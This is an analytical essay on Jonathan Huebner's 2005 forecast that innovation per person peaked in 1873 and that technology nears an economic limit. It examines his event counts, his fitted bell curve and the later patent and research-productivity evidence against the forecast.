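# Jonathan Huebner's forecast of an economic limit to technology and how it has held up

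## What did Huebner predict, and what did he count?

Jonathan Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, forecast that technological progress was nearing its end. By his count, the number of important innovations per person peaked in 1873 and has fallen since. His fitted curve drops in 2024 to a level last seen in the Dark Ages. He also estimated that by 2004 people had 85% of all the technology that would ever be worth developing, and that they would have 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038.

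Huebner's forecast contradicted what his paper described as a general consensus that technology advances exponentially and will keep doing so far into the future. For example, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2050 a thousand dollars would buy computing power comparable to that of all the human brains on Earth (Bailey, "Creative Accounting," *Reason*, 2005). By Huebner's figures, forecasters like Kurzweil were extrapolating from exponential growth that had begun to slow in the middle of the twentieth century.

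Huebner's paper claims that innovation per person has fallen, predicts when it will fall further, and attributes the decline to technology approaching a limit. These claims need different evidence, because innovation per person could have fallen even if technology is nowhere near a limit, and if there is a limit, we might not reach it on Huebner's dates.

### Who he was

Huebner earned a PhD in physics from Iowa State University in 1985, then worked in the weapons division of the Naval Air Warfare Center in China Lake, California. There he worked on navigation technology and on a program called ANGEL (Active Network Guidance and Emergency Logic), which aimed to help aircrews and their aircraft survive mishaps. His research on the history of innovation was a private project. He listed no institutional affiliation on the title page, and he states in the acknowledgement that he did the research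 independently, without outside funding, and that the conclusions are his alone.

Press coverage emphasized Huebner's employer. Bailey introduced him as a physicist at "the Pentagon's Naval Air Warfare Center", and Harper's, in *A Pentagon physicist announced that humanity's rate of technological innovation peaked*, gave the finding one sentence and didn't name him. A reader could easily have taken it for a defence study, though the Pentagon had no part in it.

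### The limit he had in mind

Huebner distinguished between two limits to technology. The laws of physics set a physical limit, which rules out perpetual motion machines. The economic limit is the total of technology that is worth its cost to develop. Engineers could dig a canal from the Pacific to the Atlantic across the continental United States, for example, but it would never earn back its cost. Huebner argued that the world will reach the economic limit first, and his paper deals only with that limit.

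The canal example illustrates the limit but also shows a difficulty with it, because new technology changes the price of digging and therefore whether a canal is worth digging. A machine that moved earth at a thousandth of today's cost might put the canal inside the limit. Huebner nonetheless treated the limit as fixed. He added up all the innovations, past and future, that his fitted curve allows for and called the total 100%. The level of technology in a given year is the share of that total that has already happened, so "85% in 2004" means that for every 85 innovations up to that year, the curve allows for only 15 more, ever. This calculation includes no costs or prices. The word "economic" comes from Huebner's interpretation of the curve, and how he got from the curve to the limit needs separate examination.

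In Huebner's model, the rate of innovation approaches zero but never reaches it, and the level of technology approaches 100% in the same way. His paper gives no date on which invention stops, although Bailey wrote that Huebner expected humanity to hit "a technological dead end by mid-century".

### The event list

Huebner measured innovation by counting the entries in a single reference book, *The history of science and technology* (2004), a 776-page chronology by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans. According to the publisher's description, the book runs from the first stone tools to the first robot surgery, with concise entries under subjects such as archaeology, biology, computers, and food and agriculture.

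Huebner counted 8,583 events in the book and used the 7,198 since the end of the Dark Ages. The other 1,385 are earlier, going back to stone tools. His data start in 1453, which is late for the end of the Dark Ages, since the name usually refers to the early Middle Ages. The date does match a break in the book, where Bunch and Hellemans end their medieval chapter in 1452 and begin the Renaissance in 1453.

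He then divided the number of events in each year by world population to get his rate of innovation, in events per year per billion people. For population he used McEvedy and Jones's historical estimates up to 1900, United Nations figures for 1910 to 1940, and US Census Bureau figures from 1950 on, including projections to 2050, which he needed to extend the curve into the future. His definition refers to "important technological developments", but the list also covers science, so a discovery with no practical use can count as much as an engine.

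Huebner conceded that the choice of events for such a list is subjective, but he defended its use with an analogy from economics. If economists had no dollar values for the world's output, only a historical list of important products, someone would have to judge which products to include. As long as the compiler applied the same standard to every period, the number of new products per head would still be a useful indicator of economic health, though much cruder than GDP. He thought the same held for innovations. The defence is reasonable, but it depends entirely on Bunch and Hellemans having judged 1995 by the standard they used for 1875, which is what his critics challenged.

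Huebner's forecast also depends heavily on dividing by population. He acknowledged that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth, but population grew faster than innovation did. His fitted curve peaks in 1873 at about 16 events a year per billion people, or roughly 21 events a year in a world of some 1.3 billion. He put the Dark Ages point, the year in which the fitted rate falls below the Dark Ages' highest rate of three events per billion, at 2024. With eight billion people alive, that rate amounts to 24 events a year. The forecast therefore implies about as many important innovations in 2024 as in 1873, from six times as many people, though it sounded like a collapse. In the Middle Ages, when fewer than half a billion people were alive, the same rate meant about one event a year.

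The forecast still implied a steep decline. The curve stood at about 5.4 events per billion in 2004, a third of its peak, and would have to fall by nearly half over the next twenty years.

The smooth curve peaks in 1873, but the highest ten-year average in the data falls around 1845. Huebner pointed out that no major war took place in that decade, and he saw the same pattern in other periods. The rate dipped during both world wars, and an earlier high in the second half of the seventeenth century, when Newton was developing calculus, came after the Thirty Years' War and the English Civil Wars and before the wars of Louis XIV's last decades.

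Huebner was surprised that the decline continued throughout the twentieth century despite better education, major advances in science and the invention of the computer. He concluded that the average person found it harder to develop a new technology in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth. He named Thomas Edison, born in 1847, as the great inventor of the golden age.

That conclusion needs an extra assumption, because an average can fall either when inventing gets harder or when the population grows fastest among people who have little chance to invent anything. Huebner observed that much of the world lives in poor countries with rapidly growing populations that contribute little to new technology. Partly for that reason, he added a second measure, the rate of invention, which divides the number of US patents granted to US residents by the US population. It peaked in 1916, four decades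 after the first measure.

### Why he thought the decline understated

Huebner believed that his curve was too optimistic, partly because it divided each year's innovations by population rather than by GDP per person. World population grew 3.77-fold between 1900 and 2000, from 1,625 million to 6,120 million. GDP per person grew 9.62-fold over the same century, from $850 to $8,175 in constant international dollars. Dividing by GDP per person instead makes the decline over the century larger by a factor of 2.55, the ratio of the two growth figures.

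The arithmetic is right, but GDP per person is a strange divisor. It rises in large part because technology improves, so a very useful invention would make the world look less innovative on this measure. It also doesn't account for the size of the population. If Huebner wanted innovations per dollar of world output, he should have divided by total GDP, and the gap would have been the full 9.62.

Education spending is a better denominator than population, because schooling is an input to invention. Huebner could not find historical figures for the world, so he used American ones. Between the school years 1949–50 and 2001–02, education spending in the United States rose from 3.3% to 7.7% of GDP. Spending per head, after inflation, grew 6.12-fold while the population grew 1.90-fold. The ratio of innovations to education spending per head would have held up as well as the ratio of innovations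 to population only if the share of GDP that the world spends on education had shrunk by a factor of 2.55 over the century. In the United States, the share more than doubled in half that time. Huebner concluded that innovations had likely held up less well against education spending than against population. He did not call this certain, which seems fair because he was judging the world from one rich country's figures. If he was right, people got fewer listed innovations out of much more schooling, which is harder to explain by population growth in poor countries.

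Huebner also argued that removing minor improvements from the list would make the curve fall faster, because he thought fundamentally new technologies made up a larger share of innovations in the nineteenth century than in recent decades. For example, Bunch and Hellemans record 37 separate events involving space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. The first flight demonstrated new technology, but most of the later ones were arguably marginal improvements that inflate the recent total.

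The 37 shuttle entries alone would hardly change the count, since they are about 4% of the just under 900 events that Huebner's fitted curve implies for those 23 years. To show that refinements are concentrated at the recent end of the list, he would have had to apply the same test to the nineteenth-century entries, which may well include successive locomotives and telegraph cables. He gave no such tally, so his claim relies on one example and on the reader assuming that it is typical.

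Huebner's idea spread more widely as an image than as a calculation. In *Our age of 'endarkenment'*, published in The Irish Times in 2011, Graeme Maxton wrote that, in Huebner's view, if science and technology were a tree, people have already found the trunk and most of the branches, and only twigs remain. Maxton was sympathetic to the idea that innovation had slowed, but he suspected that saying only twigs remain might prove "a foolhardy claim", since so much about consciousness, the oceans and the universe is still unknown.

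The image also implies more than the count can support. Maxton reported the 85% as a share of the feasible *fundamental* technologies. In the paper it is a share of all events, and the first vaccine counts the same as the thirtieth shuttle flight. Because the events are unweighted, the count doesn't distinguish major technologies from minor ones. Even if every number in the paper is correct, the largest branch could be among the missing 15%.

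### What he left open

Huebner's forecast was more guarded than the headlines. He wrote that he did not intend to predict precisely when the rate of innovation would reach a given level, because "there are unknown uncertainties in the data"; he wanted to show that the rate was falling fast. It would therefore be unfair to fault him if the rate reached a given level in 2030 rather than 2024. But his abstract gives 2018 and 2038 for the next two milestones with no margin of error, and a forecast must limit how far its dates can slip. His caveat would not excuse the forecast if the rate held steady or rose for twenty years.

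Huebner did not predict a new dark age either. His comparison with the Dark Ages concerns the rate of innovation per person, not the loss of existing technology. In his model, the level of technology keeps rising, but more and more slowly. He ends the paper with questions for readers, including whether that level might one day peak and then decline, as it did after antiquity, and whether democracy depends on innovation.

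Huebner's most important reservation was that his data might show the limits of the human brain instead of an economic limit of technology. He argued that people now face far more information than they can process, and that sending them more of it in random pieces will not make them more inventive. If the brain is the limit, certain inventions could raise the rate of innovation again. He listed technologies that filter and prioritize information, ways to improve the brain's capacity, artificial intelligence, and a highly intelligent, genetically engineered organism.

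The abstract mentions only the economic limit, but the conclusion also names a limit of the human brain and does not choose between the two. If the limit is economic, a cleverer inventor would only get through the last 15% sooner. If the limit is in the brain, the 85% measures how far human minds can get without help, and the other 15% would be a poor estimate of what is left to invent once a machine could do the inventing.

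## How did he get from a falling curve to a limit and a date?

Huebner started with an imaginary world in which the population never changes. In that world, he reasoned, the rate of innovation is close to zero at the dawn of civilization and climbs as inventions accumulate. It peaks when half of all worthwhile technology exists, then sinks towards zero as the other half runs out. Plotted over time, this makes a bell curve. Huebner used the Gaussian, the bell curve familiar from statistics:

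r = (k/σ) · exp{−(t − μ)² / 2σ²}

Here r is the rate of innovation, t is the year, μ is the year of the peak, σ is the width of the bell and k sets its height. exp{x} means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

The real population has grown enormously, so he adjusted the curve. He assumed that a larger population makes the bell taller and narrower, and he let the width shrink as a power of the population. Putting that into the first formula gives the one he used:

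r = k₁ · P^k₂ · exp{−k₃ [P^k₂ (t − μ)]²}

P is world population in billions, and r is now in events per year per billion people. The constant k₁ sets the height of the bell in a world of one billion, k₂ sets how strongly population affects the curve, and k₃ sets how narrow the bell is. Huebner chose the constants by least squares, meaning he minimized the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the yearly data from 1453 to 2003. He got k₁ = 15.11, k₂ = 0.3078, k₃ = 0.00001732 and μ = 1832.

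With a constant population, the curve would peak in 1832. Population growth delays the peak until 1873, but the top of the curve is so flat that the exact year means little. The equation gives about 15.9 events per billion in both 1850 and 1873, and 15.7 in 1900.

### Working out 2024

The date of the Dark Ages point takes a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose the population in 2024 is 7.8 billion:

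- 7.8 to the power 0.3078 is 1.882.
- 2024 is 192 years after 1832, and 192 × 1.882 is about 361.
- 361 squared, times 0.00001732, is about 2.26, and exp{−2.26} is about 0.104.
- 15.11 × 1.882 × 0.104 is about 2.96.

That is just under the threshold of three. The actual population in 2024 was closer to 8.1 billion, which lowers the result to 2.84 and means the curve crosses the threshold about a year earlier.

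The threshold matters much more than the population figure. If the Dark Ages had peaked at four events per billion, the same curve would have crossed that level in about 2014. If they had peaked at two, it would cross in about 2036. A difference of one event per billion is tiny for the medieval period. With a few hundred million people alive, it amounts to one more or one fewer entry in the event list every three years or so.

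Multiplying the rate by the population gives the number of events per year. The figures in this table come from Huebner's equation and rounded population estimates, but do not appear in his paper.

| Year | Population (billions) | Events per billion per year | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.3 | 15.9 | 21 |
| 1900 | 1.6 | 15.7 | 26 |
| 1950 | 2.6 | 13.1 | 34 |
| 1980 | 4.5 | 9.2 | 41 |
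| 2004 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 34 |
| 2024 | 7.8 | 3.0 | 23 |

On Huebner's curve, the yearly number of innovations kept rising until about 1980, a century after the rate per person peaked. *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005), the magazine article that made the forecast famous, gave "today's" rate as seven per billion people, the same as in 1600. The equation gives 6.7 for the mid-1990s, so Adler's figure fits those years better than it fits 2004.

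### From the curve to 85%

In mathematical terms, Huebner's economic limit is the integral of P·r, the events per year, over all time. The level of technology in year T is the same integral taken only up to T, divided by that total:

L(T) = 100% × (∫ P·r dt up to year T) / (∫ P·r dt over all time)

He did not print the total, but if the 7,198 events he used are 85% of it, the total is about 8,500, which leaves about 1,270 important events after 2004. By his dates, about 420 of those would happen by 2018, another 420 between 2018 and 2038, and the remaining 420 or so after that.

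The 85% is a ratio of two areas under the extrapolated curve. Adler instead derived it from the point at which the curve "hits zero", but the curve never reaches zero.

The total of 8,500 is lower than the 8,583 events Bunch and Hellemans had already listed by 2003, because the fitted curve leaves out most of the 1,385 events before 1453. Huebner acknowledged that the curve keeps falling as it goes back in time and misses the peak in antiquity. Adding the missing events would raise the 2004 level only from 85% to about 87%.

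A more serious problem is that the limit in this model depends on population. For a constant population, the area under the bell is about 6,400 events per billion people, however narrow the bell becomes. A world with a constant population of one billion would therefore run out of worthwhile technology after about 6,400 events, and one with two billion after about 12,900. If the limit were a fixed stock of possible inventions, a larger population would use it up sooner but would not double it. One could argue that more customers make more inventions worth their cost. Huebner did not make that argument, and it would mean that the limit changes with population.

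### Does a falling rate imply a limit?

Every Gaussian falls towards zero and has a finite area under it, so Huebner's choice of that curve guaranteed both a limit and a rate that would fall towards zero. The data could determine only where the limit lay. The fit can therefore be evidence that a limit exists only if the bell curve fits better than curves without one.

Forecasters in other fields have run into this problem with S-curves, which rise slowly, then quickly, then level off at a ceiling. Huebner's level of technology is a curve of this kind. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, showed that early data give a good estimate of how fast such a curve grows but very little information about where it will stop. They constructed curves that match exactly up to the point of fastest growth and then level off at different heights. If the data do not contain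 the ceiling, they argued, choosing a formula that has one yields only "spurious certainty". Their main example is oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and many later forecasters announced an imminent peak while production kept rising. Those forecasters at least knew that a ceiling existed, because oil is finite, whereas Huebner also had to establish that technology has one.

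Huebner's yearly totals peak around 1980, so his data run about two decades past the point of fastest growth. This puts him in a better position to estimate a ceiling than someone with only the early part of an S-curve. Sandberg and colleagues accept that a ceiling can be estimated well at that stage if the curve is known to be symmetric. But Huebner only assumed that the decline would mirror the rise when he chose a Gaussian, and two decades of data after the peak are too few to confirm it.

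Even a forecaster who believes in S-curves should allow for a large error. Theodore Modis, a physicist who had fitted many thousands of them, wrote in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) that the fitting programs are generally biased towards a low ceiling. He tried to correct for this in his own forecast of American Nobel laureates, but ten years later the forecast was still 18% too low. When the data cover about half the curve and each point is uncertain by 10%, he put the error on the ceiling at 20% either way, at 95% confidence. Huebner's data cover more of the curve than that, but his yearly counts are probably noisier, and he gave no error for the limit. If the true ceiling were a fifth higher than his estimate, the level in 2004 would be 71% of it instead of 85%, and the number of events still to come would more than double.

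The choice of data matters as much as the choice of curve. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, also assumed a rise and fall. He fitted a bell-shaped curve to the spacing of major milestones from the domestication of fire to the Internet, and extended it to AI. His peak falls between the Internet and AI, more than a century after Huebner's peak of 1873. He measured the complexity that each milestone adds, which Huebner did not, and treated all the milestones as equally important. With 13 fitted points, his date deserves no more trust than Huebner's.

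### The rival he fitted

Huebner says in his abstract that the model with a limit fits the data best. The only alternative he gave an equation for is an exponential in which technology grows by about 0.7% a year and doubles every century. He fitted this exponential to his own limited curve for the years 1453 to 1873, not to the events themselves, and then compared the two curves after 1873. They separate in the middle of the twentieth century, but most of the difference between them was still in the future in 2004, when the exponential was at 90% of his supposed limit and the limited curve was at 85%.

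The exponential also shows that the rate of innovation per person can fall without technology approaching a limit. It implies about 21 events a year in 1873 and 53 in 2004, or about 16 and 8 per billion people. The rate per person halves even though technology grows exponentially forever, because the population grew faster, by about 1.3% a year over the twentieth century. Huebner's data did fall short of this exponential, and the gap in 2004 between about 34 events a year on his fitted curve and 53 on the exponential is evidence of slower growth, which is a weaker finding than a limit.

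A bell curve fitted to a falling rate of innovation per person can produce a limit even when none exists. If the world produced exactly 35 important innovations every year without end, close to the fitted curve's twentieth-century average of about 34, the annual rate would be 25 per billion people with 1.4 billion alive and 4.3 per billion with 8.1 billion alive. That is a fall of more than four fifths, and a bell curve fitted to it would give a limit and a date for reaching 95% of it, even though the next thousand years would bring 35,000 more innovations.

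A plausible model of invention can produce steady addition of this kind. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, modelled new inventions as combinations of earlier ones. If every old invention remains equally useful, the number of possible pairs grows so fast that the total becomes infinite at a finite date. Fitted to US patents since 1980, this version put the date at 2027. If inventions instead go out of use at a steady exponential rate, only recent ones can combine, and the number of new inventions a year becomes constant, so the total keeps growing without reaching a limit or becoming infinite at a finite date.

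A rate can approach zero while the total grows without limit, as in a model of US productivity. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) studied total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. Since the Second World War, it has risen each year by a roughly constant amount, about 2.5% of its 1947 level. As the level rises, the same step becomes a smaller percentage, so the growth rate halves after about 40 years. The model sets no limit on productivity. An earlier version, Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022), projected ever larger gains in living standards even as growth rates converge to zero. Productivity is a different measure from a count of inventions per person, but the same mathematics applies.

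### The case for his choice

Huebner argued that without a limit, each new technology gives people more to build on, so they should become ever more productive at inventing. The rate per person should then rise exponentially, apart from minor disturbances such as wars. If that is right, a plot of the rate can show whether a limit is near, and a falling rate suggests that one is. His plot showed a decline lasting more than a century. American patents per person also looked more like a bell curve than an exponential, though they turned up again in the 1990s.

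This is a strong argument against the forecasters Huebner was answering, provided the event list is sound. Anyone who believes that technology makes people ever more inventive, and that the list captures this, has to explain why the rate fell. But the argument works only if a larger stock of technology always raises output per person. If each new step is also harder than the last, or if old inventions stop being useful, the rate can fall without any limit. Huebner wrote only that a limit, of technology or of the human brain, was the "most likely" cause, and one of his closing questions was whether there were other reasons for the decline.

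## Did innovation per person really fall?

Huebner's yearly counts, divided by world population, fall after the nineteenth century, but his critics in 2005 questioned whether the counts measure innovation and whether world population is the right divisor.

### Can a list measure innovation?

Kurzweil told Adler that Huebner had used an arbitrary list of about 7,000 events, and that arbitrary measures give meaningless results. Huebner argued that a subjective list works if its standard stays the same. Arbitrary choices alone would add noise, which doesn't produce a decline lasting more than a century. To attribute the decline to the list, Kurzweil would have had to show that its standard became stricter over time.

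A page limit could have had that effect. If the number of important developments a year grew tenfold between 1875 and 1995, and Bunch and Hellemans gave both periods about the same space, they would have had to leave out nine in ten of the recent developments. Huebner's fitted curve rises only from 26 events in 1900 to 41 in 1980. A shortage of space could explain that slow rise, but so could a real rise in important events at the same pace, and the list alone can't show which explanation is right.

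Eric Drexler, who developed some of the main ideas of nanotechnology, preferred to track capabilities directly, such as the speed of transport, the bandwidth of data channels and the cost of computation. He said that some of these had followed exponential trends and some had not. The choice of measure matters a great deal. Under Adler's version of Moore's law, chip density doubles every 18 months and so grows about a hundredfold in ten years, but a chronology might record that decade as a handful of new chips.

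Drexler's method has gaps too. Someone must choose which capabilities to track, and a person who tracked the speed of trains in 1890 would have missed X-rays and radio. The method also doesn't measure how many people it took to achieve a hundredfold improvement, which is closer to what Huebner wanted to know.

John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, accepted Huebner's findings but thought that machines were doing more of the innovating and people were noticing less of it. He argued that much of the progress in a modern car lies in the computation behind its design, supply chain and manufacture, which people no longer see as innovation. Huebner replied that it doesn't matter whether humans or machines innovate, and that anything the chroniclers of technology fail to notice is "probably a minor event".

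That reply works for a single improvement, such as a better scheduling program at one factory, but not for many improvements together. Thousands of them can make cars much cheaper and safer without any one earning an entry. Huebner also assumed that chroniclers notice important things promptly.

In a review of Huebner's paper, Smart offered another explanation. As incomes rise and technology satisfies more of people's needs, they may care less about new technology and more about personal growth, status or entertainment, where innovations are harder to count. Innovation per person would then really fall, but because of weaker demand, even though plenty might be left to invent.

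Modis agreed with Huebner that exponential growth could not last, but expected a much slower decline. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) fitted curves to thirteen sets of milestones between the big bang and the present, and concluded that complexity was already growing at its maximum rate. In 2005 he told Adler that as much change lay ahead as behind, whereas Huebner thought that only 15% of technology was still to come.

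In his 2026 paper, Modis still places the peak near the present. He expects the next cluster of milestones, around 2050, to add less complexity than AI but more than nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor combined. For 24 years he has placed the peak close to the date of writing, which makes his forecast hard to test.

### The population objection

Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, raised a different problem: the people who produce innovations are a shrinking share of the world's population. This can lower the world's rate of innovation per person even if nobody becomes less inventive. To take invented numbers, suppose some countries produce a steady 20 events a year per billion of their own people, and the rest of the world produces none. When the innovating countries have 30% of the world's population, the world rate is 6 per billion. If faster population growth elsewhere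 cuts their share to 15%, the world rate halves to 3.

The assumption that a few countries do most of the innovating is realistic. Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, found that for the last three centuries one or two countries accounted for half of the world's innovations while having less than 10% of its population.

Huebner's curve drops from 15.9 events per billion people in 1873 to 5.4 in 2004. The objection explains the whole decline only if the innovating countries' share of world population fell by about two thirds, say from 30% to 10%. If their share only halved, that would lower the rate to about 8, and those countries must also have become about a third less inventive per person to bring it down to 5.4.

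Population growth in poor countries can't explain the decline in Huebner's second measure, American patents per resident. Bailey reported in Reason that it had fallen to half its peak by 1985. Changes in patent law might explain some of the decline; the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* notes that the law changed a lot over the period.

In a second check described in the same article, Woodley (2012) divided the Bunch and Hellemans events by the population of developed countries only, and the resulting index still correlates with Huebner's. This is some evidence that population growth in poor countries doesn't explain the whole decline. But two series can correlate closely even if one falls by a quarter and the other by two thirds, so the decline may be much shallower in developed countries.

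### A count from Wikipedia

Buera and colleagues built a much longer list. They started with all English Wikipedia articles tagged as science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and used a language model to pick out those about technological innovations. The model then extracted the year each innovation first worked, the country and the type of inventor. After removing duplicates and inventions that were fictional or never worked, they had 54,079 innovations up to 1999, more than six times the 8,583 events in Bunch and Hellemans.

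Their instructions excluded scientific theories, historical events and minor variants of a product, so the iPhone would qualify but the iPhone 13 would not. These rules should remove most repeated entries of the kind that worried Huebner, such as the 37 shuttle events.

In this dataset, innovations per person for the whole world rose over the very long run and levelled off in the second half of the twentieth century, as population growth caught up with growth in innovations. Each point in the series is the number of innovations in the previous 50 years divided by population. Such a long window delays the first sign of a decline, but a steep decline that began in 1873 would still be visible. Applying the same method to Huebner's fitted curve gives roughly 670 events per billion people in 1900, 580 in 1950 and 320 in 1999, a fall of about half that does not appear in the Wikipedia series.

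The results for individual countries avoid the population objection, because Buera and colleagues divide each country's innovations by its own population. Britain's rate was extraordinarily high during and after the first Industrial Revolution and has stagnated since. The German and French rates fell notably after the Second World War. The American rate has risen steadily for more than two centuries and by the late twentieth century was about twice the British one. Something like Huebner's decline therefore occurred in some of the countries that once led, but not in the United States, which overtook them. The American result also conflicts with Huebner's patent series, in which the United States became less inventive per person for most of the twentieth century.

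The strength of this evidence depends on whether Wikipedia covers all periods equally well. Buera and colleagues checked their data against patent applications from 1970 to 1999 and found that countries with many patents per person also had many Wikipedia innovations per person. English-speaking countries did not stand out as a group, although the United States had roughly 3 to 7 innovations per 1,000 patents for most of 1960 to 1999, compared with about one in Britain, France, Germany and Italy.

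These checks compare countries with one another within a few decades, so they can't show whether Wikipedia covers the 1880s as thoroughly as the 1980s. Its volunteers may well write more about technology they have used than about Victorian machinery, which would inflate the recent count, whereas a page limit in a printed chronology would shrink it. The level world rate after 1950 could therefore hide a mild decline, but only a very large bias could hide a fall as steep as Huebner's.

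Buera and colleagues stopped at 1999 because Wikipedia may not yet list more recent innovations comprehensively. That gave editors about a quarter of a century to catch up, whereas Huebner used events up to 2003 from a book published in 2004. Late recording could explain part of the drop in yearly totals after about 1980, and his estimate of the limit depends heavily on those years. But it can't explain a decline that started in the nineteenth century.

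### Other lists and the patent record

Huebner's series resembles some others. According to the Adam Smith Institute, Woodley found a correlation of 0.865 with figures from Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*, a survey of major contributions to the arts and sciences. He also found a correlation of 0.853 with an index that Gary (1993) computed from Isaac Asimov's *Chronology of Science and Discovery*. A correlation of 1 would mean the two series follow each other exactly, apart from scale.

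These figures are high, but they are weak evidence for the recent decline. Two series that both rise for centuries can correlate strongly even if they diverge near the end. Murray's survey also stops in 1950, and nearly three quarters of the fall on Huebner's curve between 1873 and 2004 comes after that date.

The lists may also share a bias. Murray measured importance partly by how much space encyclopaedias give to individuals. Reputations take decades to settle, and it is easier to write an entry about Edison than about a laboratory with two hundred staff. Asimov, Bunch and Hellemans faced the same difficulties when they chose events for their chronologies. The agreement between the lists is good evidence that Huebner didn't pick an eccentric book, but weaker evidence that the decline is real, because historians who rely on similar sources tend to overlook the same things.

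Gary's index implies that innovation per person fell roughly fivefold over a century in which population grew almost fourfold. The yearly number of innovations would then have fallen by only about a fifth, so most of the per-person decline comes from population growth here too.

A study of US patents supports Huebner without relying on a historian's list. Hyejin Youn and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute analysed patents back to 1790, Vice reported. They used the codes the patent office assigns to the technologies in each invention. A light bulb, for example, combines electricity, a filament, an inert gas and a glass bulb. A code that appears for the first time marks a new technology, and a new set of codes marks a new combination. The rate at which new technologies appeared grew exponentially until about 1870, then peaked.

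That date is close to Huebner's 1873 and doesn't depend on population figures, though it does depend on how the patent office classifies inventions, and the office may file a new kind of device under an old code. The study also found that since the peak, a steady 40% or so of patents have refined an existing combination, while the other 60% or so have introduced a new one. Youn and colleagues concluded that inventors still had "a practically infinite space of technological configurations" to explore. Their results fit Huebner's belief that people have found most of the major branches of technology, but not his belief that little is left to invent.

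### Research productivity

Innovation per person is a poor measure of how hard invention has become, since most people never try to invent anything. Economists instead measure research productivity, which is the progress made per researcher or per unit of research effort. The best-known study, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, reported falling research productivity in semiconductors, crops and health, according to the summary in *The Innovation Paradox* (2023). The semiconductor result matters for Drexler's proposal because it shows that a capability can improve quickly while invention gets harder. Chips improved exponentially for decades, but each doubling took more research than the last.

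More recent figures for the American economy also suggest a decline. Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, reports that GDP per person grew by about 2.5% a year from 1948 to 1973, 2% from 1974 to 1999 and 1.4% since 2000. The number of researchers has more than doubled since the early 1970s, so growth per researcher has fallen by roughly 70% or more. Part of that fall may come from measuring progress in percentages, which shrink under the additive growth that Jones, López-Salido and Philippon found.

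Ritter notes that the paper by Bloom and colleagues, despite its title, mainly shows that research yields less growth per unit of effort, not why. One explanation is that researchers have already made the easiest discoveries, which comes closest to Huebner's economic limit. Another is the burden of knowledge: as knowledge accumulates, researchers must train longer to reach the frontier, which leaves less time for discoveries. *The Innovation Paradox* cites a 2009 study by Jones in which inventors' age at first invention rose. The burden of knowledge looks more like Huebner's limit of the human brain. A third explanation is that funding agencies and universities are at fault, in which case reform could reverse the decline.

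Research still pays well, which counts against the idea that technology is close to its economic limit. Ritter cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that each dollar of federal non-defence research adds roughly $2 to $5 to GDP over the following three decades.

Other researchers have looked at the content of inventions instead of economic growth. They call a patent or paper disruptive if later work cites it without also citing the work it built on, which suggests it replaced its predecessors. Park and colleagues (2023) studied 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents from 1945 to 2010 and found that both became less disruptive, a result also summarized in *The Innovation Paradox*. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of such studies, includes an earlier one by Funk and Owen-Smith, who found a decline across 2.9 million US patents from 1977 to 2005.

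The result doesn't seem to depend on one formula. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) lists a study of physics papers from 1893 to 2019 in which six of seven measures fell. But these measures are averages per patent or paper, so if the number of minor patents grows quickly, the average falls even when major ones appear as often as before.

Falling research productivity is good evidence that invention has become harder for inventors, which is how Huebner interpreted his curve. But it doesn't establish that innovation per person fell. If each researcher produces half as much but twice as large a share of the population does research, innovation per person stays the same. Slow growth also doesn't prove that inventions are scarce. Faster, Please!'s *Why American growth falters despite abundant ideas* describes a Census Bureau study in which patents flourished while economic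 growth faltered.

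## What has happened since 2005?

Huebner's event list ends in 2003, but the US patent office still publishes yearly counts, so anyone can update his second measure, the rate of invention.

### Patents per American

Huebner called the patent "a basic unit of technology" and contrasted the exact yearly count of patents with a subjective list of innovations. In his data, patents per American peaked in 1916 and began rising again only in the 1990s. He plotted ten-year averages, the last for 1990 to 1999.

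In a 2005 review of Huebner's work, Smart used newer figures from other patent office tables and found that patents per person had returned to 95% of their peak. He didn't know why Huebner had left out the newer figures. Huebner probably did so because he used ten-year averages and his patent data ended in 2001, leaving too few years for another average.

Decade averages may also explain the 95% figure. According to yearly totals in USPTO's *U.S. Patent Activity* (2008), which include design and plant patents, Americans received about 339 patents per million people in 2003. That was 82% of the rate in the best single year, 1916, when they received 411 per million, but roughly 95% of the 1910s average of about 359.

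The recovery then stalled for several years before the rate passed its old peak in 2013. The table covers only patents for inventions. Up to 1979, the figures are total grants minus grants to foreign residents, which slightly understates the American number because the foreign figure includes designs. From 1999, they come from *U.S. Granted Patents* (2021), a series in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database that assigns each patent to the home country of its first-named inventor. The populations are rounded estimates.

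| Year | Patents to US residents | US population (millions) | Patents per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 11,123 | 43 | 259 |
| 1916 | 40,125 | 102 | 393 |
| 1947 | 18,522 | 144 | 129 |
| 1979 | 29,396 | 225 | 131 |
| 1999 | 83,911 | 279 | 301 |
| 2008 | 77,501 | 304 | 255 |
| 2012 | 121,026 | 314 | 385 |
| 2013 | 133,593 | 316 | 423 |
| 2019 | 167,115 | 328 | 509 |
| 2020 | 164,572 | 332 | 496 |

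The ten-year averages Huebner preferred show the same pattern, with about 345 patents per million people in the 1910s and 441 in 2011–2020. A bell curve does not fit a series that falls by two thirds and then climbs well past its old peak, so the patent record no longer supports his limit.

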